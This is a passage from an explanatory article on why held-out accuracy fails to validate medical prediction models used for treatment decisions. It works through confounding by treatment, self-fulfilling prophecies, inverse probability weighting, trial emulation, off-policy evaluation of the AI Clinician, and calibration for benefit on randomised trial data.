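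### Restricting the data to treated or untreated patients

Training a model only on people who do not take a drug does not remove the confounding from its estimate of risk without the drug. If PREDICT's developers had trained it only on people not taking blood-pressure drugs, the 75-year-old's predicted risk would again have been around 11%, because the prediction would have come from people healthy enough not to need the drugs.

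The restriction causes more bias if it also excludes everyone who starts the drug later. Patients who die in the first month stay in the data because they have no time to start the drug, while those who survive and start it in the second year are removed. The remaining group therefore contains too many early deaths, which makes the drug look better than it is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

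Research on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body does the work of a failing heart or lungs, often includes only treated patients. ECMO is costly and has high complication rates, so doctors want to know who will benefit. *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO* (Pladet, Barten and colleagues, 2023) identifies 58 models that predict death in these patients. All 58 were developed using only patients who were already on the machine, although 11 of the publications were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

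The models were not very accurate. The two most often tested by other researchers had average AUCs between 0.66 and 0.70. But higher accuracy would not have made them suitable for deciding whether to start ECMO. Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 60% risk of death on ECMO. If her risk without it is 95%, her doctors should probably start, and if it is 55%, they should not. Her doctors cannot learn her risk without ECMO from the data, because every patient in the data received it. In practice, even the 60% may be wrong for her, because the model was trained on patients whom doctors had judged suitable for ECMO, and she may differ from them in ways that nobody recorded.

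Van Geloven and colleagues give a similar example from surgery. EuroSCORE predicts death after a heart operation. Its developers suggested using it to help decide whether to operate, but their data included only patients who had the operation.

### Ignoring treatment

The remaining option is to leave treatment out of the model and train it on all patients. The model then predicts risk under current care, which can mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with a history of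 asthma were less likely to die.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, it would have denied them the care that kept their risk low.

The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had also learned, so they chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the weight on asthma.

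Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared, 0.857, but it too rated asthma patients as low-risk. It also gave low-risk ratings to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest deleting the asthma term from the model or redrawing it by hand. An accuracy test is a poor way to judge that repair. Asthma patients presumably survived more often in the test records as well, so the repaired model might score slightly worse than the original. The records also don't show how much risk the model should assign to an asthma patient treated at home.

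At the invented hospital from earlier, a model that correctly predicted the risk of death without the drug would look badly calibrated. It would predict a 50% risk for severe patients, but only 34% of them died under the care they received.

Whether the original pneumonia model is correct therefore depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for a health insurer, which needs to know only patients' risk under current care, but not for deciding how to treat them.

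QRISK3, the British heart-risk score, has a less obvious form of the flaw. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Someone may therefore have a low score because similar people went on to take statins. A doctor who withheld statins because of that score would be relying on the benefit of a drug the patient would not be taking.

### Doctors' suspicions among the inputs

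A model that excludes treatment data can still pick up doctors' decisions through its other inputs. For example, an order for an unplanned lactate test often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays that tested models using only administrative data and records of staff activity. These models came close to the published results of models that used the full record, even though they had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes.

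Such a model may be accurate and still give the doctor little new information. Yang and colleagues report that an early sepsis model from Epic, a maker of patient-record software, had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.47, no better than chance, once researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The difference is not an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors' judgement, because the exclusion also changes which patients are in the test. Not every sepsis model has this weakness. In a comparable check on an updated version, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

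### Predictions that make themselves true

When doctors change treatment because of a prediction, they change the outcome too. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's accuracy can hold steady or improve while these changes harm patients, so checking accuracy may not reveal the harm.

One example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients unnecessary side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its prediction on how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up treating the patients who gain little and turning away those who would have gained more. Without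 radiotherapy, the patients with fast-growing tumours die even sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, split equally between groups A and B, and has always treated all of them. It introduces a model that correctly predicts 70% survival in group A and 40% in group B, and it stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

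| | Group A (500) | Group B (500) | Everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if treated | 70% | 40% | | |
| Survival if untreated | 50% | 10% | | |
| Actual survival before the model | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Actual survival with the model | 70% | 10% | 40% | 0.81 |

The change caused 150 more deaths. The hospital withdrew the treatment from group B, where it saved 30 in every 100 patients, compared with only 20 in every 100 in group A. The hospital could not have learned from the model's predictions that this was a mistake, because they contained only the first row of the table and the decision also depended on the second.

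The AUC rises because the groups' survival rates are now further apart. When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is ½ × (1 + the share of survivors who had the higher score − the share of the dead who had it). Before the change, group A, which had the higher score, accounted for 350 of the 550 survivors and 150 of the 450 deaths, so the AUC was ½ × (1 + 0.64 − 0.33) = 0.65. Afterwards, it accounted for 350 of the 400 survivors and 150 of the 600 deaths, so the AUC was ½ × (1 + 0.875 − 0.25) = 0.81.

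The theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple setting:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic that the model uses each have only two possible values.
- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this means treating one group and not the other.
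- The mix of patients stays the same.

Some models harm patients while their AUC stays the same or rises. Suppose that doctors use a model to reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, that the treatment helps patients with good and poor predictions alike, and that neither group is certain to live or die. Reserving the treatment cannot lower survival in the group with good predictions or raise it in the other, so the gap between them never narrows and the AUC cannot fall.

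Whether using the model harms patients depends on whose treatment it changes. If everyone received the treatment before, the only change is that low-scoring patients lose a treatment that works, whereas if no one did, the only change is that high-scoring patients gain one. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a high AUC does not guarantee that decisions based on the model will help patients, even if other hospitals have confirmed that AUC.

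The same reasoning tells someone who knows the earlier treatment policy what a change in AUC means.

| With the model, doctors treat | Before the model, they treated | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
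| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row is the usual situation for a new preventive drug, and there a fall in AUC is good news. Take two equal groups with heart-attack risks of 30% and 10%, none of whom take the drug. Doctors start giving it to the high-risk group, whose risk drops to 15%. In 1,000 patients this prevents 75 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the groups are now more alike. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it for having worked. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their version of the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, not as a way to evaluate new ones.)

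Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found the harmful pattern with treatment effects of ordinary size, including some cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These simulations don't establish how often the pattern occurs in practice, because real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and most models produce a range of scores from many inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. The theorem gives less cause for concern about statins and similar drugs. If a drug helps everyone and doctors give it to high-risk patients, any harm from taking low-risk patients off it would lower the AUC.

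The danger is greatest where doctors withhold treatment from patients who are expected to do badly, because it is scarce or seems futile. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly in this way, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that plans to give extra rehabilitation to knee-replacement patients with a poor predicted recovery. Because money is short, the hospital instead gives the sessions to patients with the best predictions, and the others recover badly, as predicted. The model and its initial accuracy would be the same under either plan.

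The problem is clearest in predictions about survival after a coma or cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because a test indicates that a patient will not recover, the patient dies and the test appears to have been right. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) points out that false positives, patients who would have recovered, then go unnoticed because the outcome always seems to confirm the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, cites evidence that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions have affected survival.

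### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the invented example, because the model predicted that 40% of group B would survive and only 10% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when doctors use a model calibrated on past data to decide whom to treat, it stays calibrated only if, in every group, either treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This is because the same predictions can match the outcome rates both before and after only if those rates have not changed.

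"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts. A maker therefore cannot present stable calibration as evidence that the model saves lives. The paper also concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. A hospital might use a model to identify patients whose survival radiotherapy does not prolong, and stop giving it to them. Their survival would not change and the model would stay calibrated, but the patients would be spared the side effects.

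Poor calibration after deployment is just as easy to misread, which matters for how regulators monitor devices after launch. In the heart-attack example, the model predicted a risk of 30% in the treated group and only 15% had a heart attack, which is a success. In group B, the same kind of mismatch meant that 150 people had died. An engineer who saw only that the predictions had drifted might retrain the model on the new data in either case. For group B, the retrained model would predict 10% survival. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.81, but the hospital would keep withholding a treatment that would raise survival to 40%.

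### Where accuracy is nearly enough

Much medical AI only detects a condition the patient already has, and accuracy is a far better guide to these tools. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, told the Science Media Centre that the issues van Amsterdam and colleagues raise are "not quite so acute for diagnostics as currently deployed".

An accuracy test does not have to show that a treatment works when other evidence already does. In the earlier example, software looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists can check what it finds, and there is an established treatment. If the software finds 90 of 100 clots and radiologists alone would have found 80, ten more patients get the treatment, and earlier research indicates how much they are likely to gain from it.

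However, that evidence has to apply to the extra patients. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets out what must be true for a more sensitive test to improve health. A study of accuracy can show that the test finds more cases, but the assumption that treatment does those patients more good than harm needs separate support. If the ten extra clots were so small that they would have dissolved anyway, treatment would expose those patients to a risk of bleeding without benefiting them.

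Van Geloven and colleagues accept that doctors can sometimes make a treatment decision knowing only the patient's risk with treatment or only the risk without it. If the risk without treatment is very low, there is little to gain from treating, however well the treatment works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, doctors may reasonably decide against it. Pladet, Luijken and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, go further and argue that "not all treatment decisions require counterfactual predictions". ECMO is often a last resort, so the risk of death without it may not be informative, and they think that a model of risk under current care could help doctors decide whether to start. Their argument is persuasive when death without ECMO is nearly certain, because doctors then already know one of the two risks. It is weaker for patients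 who might survive without ECMO. A risk under current care would average over patients who got ECMO and patients who did not, so it would mean something different at a hospital that used ECMO more freely. Pladet, Luijken and colleagues acknowledge that users would need details of how doctors had been assigning it.

Even when accuracy isn't enough, a doctor comparing two options still needs sound estimates of risk. According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), if a model is calibrated in the population where doctors use it, treating only patients whose predicted risk is above a chosen threshold does no worse on average than treating everybody or nobody. This assumes that the threshold is right, meaning that somebody already knows the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

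The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole. In the paper's example of 50 men and 50 women, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for half of these people and 20% for the other half, and both figures match the overall results.

| Predicted risk | Men | Their actual risk | Women | Their actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
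| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

Doctors who followed the model would treat ten men whose risk was too low to justify treatment and would not treat ten women whose risk was high enough. Treating nobody would be better for the men than following the model, and treating everybody would be better for the women. Checking calibration separately in men and women would reveal both errors.

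## Can patient records show that a predicted treatment effect is right?

An ordinary accuracy test compares each prediction with what happened under whatever treatment the doctor chose, so it can penalise a correct prediction of a patient's risk without a drug if the patient took it. Researchers can adjust the test to estimate how well the predictions would have matched outcomes if every patient had gone without the drug. Few developers have done so. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) cites a review of 13 studies that predicted risk under a specified treatment. None of them assessed how well the predictions performed.

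### Weighting the untreated patients

At the invented hospital, 500 patients went without the drug and 90 of them (18%) died. That rate understates the risk of death without the drug, because only 100 of the 500 were severely ill, compared with half of all patients. A researcher can correct for this by counting some patients more than others. One in five severely ill patients went untreated, so each of them counts five times. Four in five mildly ill patients went untreated, so each of them counts 1.25 times.

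| Untreated patients | Number | Deaths | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Mild | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 90 (18%) | | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

The weighted death rate is 30%, which is the correct rate for a hospital that gives no one the drug. Each weight is 1 divided by the probability that a patient of that kind went untreated, so the method is called *inverse probability weighting*. Applying the same method to the treated patients gives 17.5%. The difference between the two rates, 12.5 percentage points, is the drug's average effect.

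Boyer and colleagues apply such weights to a model's prediction error. If Y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, and X stands for the characteristics that influenced treatment, the estimated error without the drug is

(1/n) × Σ (Y − predicted risk)² / P(no drug | X),

where the sum covers only the untreated patients but n counts everyone. A lower figure is better. At the invented hospital, the weights change which of two models looks more accurate.

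| Model | Severe | Mild | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | 34% | 9% | 0.153 | 0.183 |
| Risk without the drug | 50% | 10% | 0.166 | 0.170 |

On the ordinary test, the model of current care scores better than the model a doctor needs when deciding whether to start the drug. The weighted test reverses that ranking. Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The ordinary test gave errors of 2.9 for a standard model and 5.5 for one designed to predict untreated outcomes. The models' true errors in predicting outcomes without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0 respectively, and the weighted estimates matched these on average.

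Testing a tool on untreated patients without weighting them can mislead. Keogh and van Geloven call this the "subset approach". Suppose a tool has no information on severity and correctly predicts an average 30% risk of death without the drug. Only 18% of the untreated patients died, so the tool would look badly calibrated until the researcher applied the weights. To calculate the weights, the researcher needs to know how ill each patient was, even though the tool does not use that information. A maker's test data may therefore have to include more than the tool's inputs.

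Patients can also start a treatment long after the prediction. Keogh and van Geloven count such a patient as untreated until the day treatment starts, then drop them from the analysis and give more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. They tested this on 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant, using models that predicted the risk that a patient would die, or become too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted outcome rates. The models also ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant (AUC 0.78), but their ranking of patients by risk with a transplant was little better than chance (AUC 0.55).

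### A test on heart-risk scores

Boyer and colleagues also tested two models of cardiovascular risk on data from a study of people in six US communities. They selected 4,149 participants aged 40 to 75 with no history of statin use or cardiovascular disease. Of these, 288 later had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. Both models used the same inputs, such as age, smoking and cholesterol. One did not account for statins that people started during follow-up. The other was designed to predict risk without statins, so its developers stopped following people once they started one and gave more weight to similar people who did not.

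The table compares an ordinary accuracy test with three adjusted ones. The "outcome model" test uses people who stayed off statins to estimate the error for everyone with similar characteristics. The "doubly robust" test combines this method with weighting. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the model behind the weights is correct.

| Test | Error, statins ignored | Error, statin-free model | AUC, statins ignored | AUC, statin-free model |
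|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Weighted | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Outcome model | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The model that ignored statins scores slightly better on the ordinary test, but the other model scores better on all three adjusted tests. The model that ignored statins also tended to underestimate people's risk without them. However, the two models' errors on the doubly robust test differ by only 0.003, less than the standard error of either. The three adjusted tests should also give the same results, apart from chance, but some of their results differ by two to three standard errors. Boyer and colleagues take this as a sign that at least one of the models used to make the adjustments is wrong. They also had to guess the month in which people started statins, because the study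 asked about them only at occasional examinations. A regulator could reasonably ask a maker for the results of all four tests, since no single test would show the disagreement.

### What the adjustment assumes

The adjusted tests depend on three assumptions:

- *No unmeasured confounding*: the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.
- *Overlap*, or positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of getting the treatment in question.
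- *Consistency*: the treatment in the data is the same as the treatment in the claim.

Researchers can check overlap, at least for the characteristics in the data. If the invented hospital had given the drug to 499 of its 500 severe patients, the one remaining patient would have a weight of 500, and the estimated death rate for severe patients without the drug would be 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient died. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 320 for the hospital's 500 untreated patients, so weighting loses about a third of the information.

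Consistency depends partly on how the treatment is defined. A reviewer can ask whether "treatment" means prescribing the drug or taking it, and whether a dose on the third day counts the same as one in the first hour.

Patient records cannot show whether there is unmeasured confounding. Suppose a drug does nothing for patients with severe disease, and doctors tended to withhold it from those who looked frail, without recording why. The treated patients would then tend to do better than the untreated ones, and the records would not show that the difference came from frailty rather than the drug.

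| Severe patients | On the drug | Of whom died | No drug | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 60 (60%) | 75 | 45 (60%) |
| Not frail | 300 | 60 (20%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| All | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The hospital's records contain only the bottom row, which is identical to the row for severe patients in the original example, where the drug saved lives. Weighting by severity still gives a 50% risk of death without the drug, but the true risk is now 34%, the same as with the drug.

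An imperfect adjustment may be better than none. When Keogh and van Geloven broke the assumptions in simulations, their estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than those from the subset approach.

### Imitating a randomised trial

Studies of patient records can also go wrong through poor design, for instance by starting to follow treated and untreated patients at different moments. To avoid this, researchers use *target trial emulation*, in which they write the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer their question and then follow it as closely as they can using existing data. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and ends, and which outcome to measure. This prevents some errors, such as immortal time bias, but confounding remains possible because doctors chose the treatments.

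If the target trial has been run, researchers can compare its results with those from patient records. RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project, did this for 32 drug trials using three US databases of insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between the drugs. The team matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, using each patient's estimated probability of getting one drug rather than the other. It chose trials that looked feasible to imitate, with enough patients and the main confounders in the data, so the trials were not a random sample.

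The team later divided the trials into 16 that they had been able to imitate closely and 16 that they had not.

| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | Close imitations | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

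Adjustment could make a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning that patients on the drug had cardiovascular events at 87% of the rate of those on placebo. In the claims data, the hazard ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

Several features of a trial made it hard to imitate:

- Patients started treatment in hospital. Insurance claims do not show drugs given there, so the team could follow patients only from their first prescription after discharge, and missed early effects.
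- Patients had to stop their usual medicines when they joined. In IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85 in favour of the new treatment, while the claims data gave 1.13 against it.
- The trial selected patients who had already responded well to one of the treatments.
- The drug's effect took a long time to appear, and patients in ordinary care stopped taking it sooner.
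- The trial used a placebo, and the only available substitute was a much cheaper drug whose users probably differed in income. For one such diabetes drug, the trial found no effect on cardiovascular events (1.00) and the claims data suggested a benefit (0.81).

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the project's results in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting treatment in hospital, stopping usual medicines and delayed effects explained much of the disagreement.

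Even a close imitation of a trial could give a different result. One study that the team rated as close gave a hazard ratio of 0.67 for a blood thinner when the trial had found 1.12. Chance may explain this, because a sister trial of the same drug found 0.68. The team also defined "close" after seeing the results, which may have made the method look more accurate than it is. A review by Wang, Tang and colleagues provides a partial check, using 106 pairs of trials and imitations, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and imitation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. But only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had a public protocol, and researchers who already know a trial's result can adjust their analysis until it agrees.

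Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a stricter test. In *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) presented forecasts of seven trials, six of which had results. Four of those six forecasts fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecast for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets in diabetes, was 0.85 and the result was 0.86, although the raw data had given 0.54. Another of the four was easy to get right because the trial stopped early and its interval was wide (0.59 to 2.79). One of the two misses was GRADE, where the claims data showed no difference between diabetes treatments (1.01) but the trial found one (0.79).

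These comparisons are encouraging for studies of drugs, but they test a drug's average effect across all patients in a trial. An AI system that claims to identify which patients benefit must correctly predict how the effect differs between patients. It could reproduce the trial's average exactly and still be wrong about who benefits.

### Negative controls and sensitivity analyses

A reviewer who cannot rule out hidden confounding can ask the maker to look for signs of it using a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment should not affect. At the invented hospital, the infection drug should not prevent broken hips in the year after discharge. If untreated patients had more broken hips even after weighting for severity, the doctors had probably been withholding the drug from frail people. A *positive control* checks whether the analysis detects a well-established effect.

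RCT-DUPLICATE included 35 control outcomes of both kinds, and 83% came out as expected. In one study with a failed control, patients taking one drug to prevent blood clots went into hospital with pneumonia less often than patients taking another, though neither drug should affect pneumonia. But control outcomes were an imperfect guide to the main result. Most of the studies with a failed control still agreed well with their trials. The study of a heart-failure drug passed its negative control but found no benefit (1.02), although the trial had found a clear one (0.80).

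A *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example with the useless drug, frail patients were three times as likely to die as other severe patients, and three times as common among the untreated as among the treated. If the two ratios are equal, each has to be at least about 2.7 for confounding to produce the whole apparent effect. A reviewer can then ask doctors whether they know of an unrecorded factor that strong, and in a hospital frailty could easily be one.

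Wang and Schneeweiss also propose a sensitivity analysis that uses existing trials. Researchers first imitate a completed trial and measure the difference between their result and the trial's. They then use the same data and methods on a new question, such as the effect in a new group of patients, and correct the answer for a similar discrepancy. The correction assumes the bias is about the same for both questions, which nobody can test without running the second trial. When the team tried it on injected and oral semaglutide, two reasonable ways of balancing the patients gave small discrepancies in opposite directions. In one of the two analyses, the correction moved the estimate away from the known result.

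### The AI Clinician

Some systems recommend a whole course of treatment instead of predicting the effect of one decision. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It suggests doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues built it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one US hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. At every step, the program classified the patient's condition as one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

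Nobody had treated a patient according to these recommendations, so the researchers used *off-policy evaluation* to estimate their value from the records. They tested the system on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The paper concluded that the value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices, but called for prospective trials.

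Off-policy evaluation extends the weighting described above to a series of decisions. In its simplest form, a patient counts only if the doctors followed the recommended policy at every step, and the weight is 1 divided by the probability that doctors would make that whole sequence of choices. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, a patient who got it at all 18 steps has a weight of 2^18, or 262,144, so a few patients can determine the result.

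Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone also scored higher than the doctors. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". Patients who need neither treatment tend to be less ill, so their survival can raise the score of a policy that withholds both. The low mortality of patients whose doses matched the AI's advice could also reflect how ill they were, because doctors may depart from typical doses when a patient is deteriorating.

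Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within four hours, and the summary of that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the drug had been unnecessary. Their rebuilt version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. It used one-hour steps and a sicker group of patients, so this result does not show that the original would have made the same mistake.

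They also complained that the evaluation gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would have treated differently. This is how weighting works, and it is harmless when many comparable patients remain, but later studies suggest that often very few do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a language model's sepsis recommendations on 500 patients and reports an effective sample size of 1.9, compared with 500 for the doctors' own policy. Lee and colleagues note that the 1.9 does not apply to their other method, which predicts outcomes with a fitted model. But such a model has to extrapolate where no patient received the recommended treatment.

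Larger datasets do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies for stroke in a registry of about 129,000 patients. In one analysis, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, far below the 10% minimum that is a common rule of thumb. Two estimates of the policy's benefit differed by 0.055, well over the researchers' limit of 0.02. After they adjusted the reward for measured confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. This agreement gives some support to the calculation, but both estimates could still share a bias from something the registry does not record.

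Other researchers have studied how doctors respond to such advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* gave physicians six sepsis cases in a simulated intensive-care unit and showed them both safe and unsafe recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored critical-care physicians' choices against experts' ratings of each combination of doses. Experiments like these can show whether doctors would follow bad advice, but they cannot establish which doses save lives.

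### When records are enough

Patient records can be enough to reject a model. If a maker says that its software predicts patients' risk of death without a drug, but its predictions are far from the weighted death rates under every plausible adjustment, the regulator has good reason to reject the claim without waiting for a trial.

Patient records can also sometimes support a claim. They do this best when the claim compares two established drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients, for reasons that appear in the data. The maker should also be able to use the same records and methods to reproduce the result of an existing trial. A regulator could then reasonably accept the records as evidence that the effect extends to a somewhat older population, or that a risk score correctly estimates the outcome on one of the drugs.

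The case for a randomised trial is strongest when doctors choose treatment by how ill a patient looks, as in intensive care, or when software recommends something that doctors rarely do. A policy that departs further from current practice might improve care more, but the records contain fewer patients to test it on.

Small effects are also hard to confirm from patient records. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the results of trials and claims studies differed enough that a hazard ratio of 0.85 in the claims data would be compatible with a trial result anywhere from about 0.58 to 1.26. Some of that spread is chance, and some comes from trials that the team could not imitate closely. But if a maker has only patient records to support its software's prediction that a drug will reduce deaths by 15%, the drug could actually do harm.

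## What can randomised trial data show that held-out accuracy cannot?

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Frail patients are about equally common in both arms, even if nobody recorded who was frail, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce reflects the treatment. The same holds within any group that researchers form from facts known before treatment began. A maker whose software predicts how much a drug will help each kind of patient can therefore test those predictions on a trial that someone else has already run.

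### Comparing predicted and observed benefit

Suppose researchers once tested the invented hospital's drug on 4,000 patients, giving it to a random half. A company runs its software on the patients' details from before treatment to get each patient's predicted benefit. This is the number of percentage points by which the drug should lower their risk of death. The company then sorts the patients by predicted benefit into four groups of 1,000, each with about 500 on the drug and 500 off it, and compares the death rates with and without the drug in each group.

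| Predicted benefit | Died without the drug | Died on the drug | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| 5 points | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| 15 points | 36% | 22% | 14 points |
| 30 points | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| All patients: 12.5 points | 30% | 17.5% | 12.5 points |

The software predicts the average effect correctly and ranks the groups in the right order, but it exaggerates the differences between them. The error matters most in the first row, where a hospital that trusted the software would withhold the drug and 8 more patients in every 100 would die. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point benefit runs from about 5 to 11.

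*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* calls the agreement between predicted and true effects *calibration for benefit*. One measure is the average gap between the two, which is zero here. Another is the slope of a line fitted through the groups when observed benefit is plotted against predicted benefit. The ideal slope is 1, but here it is 0.33, so observed benefit rose by only about one point for every three extra points of predicted benefit. The software does well on *discrimination for benefit*, the ability to rank patients by how much they stand to gain.

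The comparison is fair only if the software was not trained on the outcomes of the patients in the test. Otherwise it may have learned chance differences between the trial arms, and the test would count them as correct predictions. Developers with a single trial can train on part of it and test on the rest, but *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) recommends independent data.

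### Better at outcomes, worse at benefit

The model that best predicts outcomes may not best predict the benefit of treatment. "Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice" showed this by comparing two models on 1,000 simulated patients whose true benefit was known. The first model used few characteristics, but they included both of those that changed the treatment's effect. The second used more characteristics but ignored how one of those two changed the effect. The second model explained more of the variation in outcomes (33% against 26%), so a reviewer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have chosen it. But it explained just 32% of the variation in true benefit, while the first explained 95%.

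They found something similar in a real trial of 1,032 people whose depression had persisted after three weeks on the drug sertraline. The trial randomly assigned them either to add a second drug, mirtazapine, or to switch to it. Six weeks later, 36% of those who added it and 31% of those who switched were in remission. Two models predicted remission about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76. Yet the model with the higher AUC had a negative slope for benefit, meaning the patients it predicted would gain most from switching tended to gain least.

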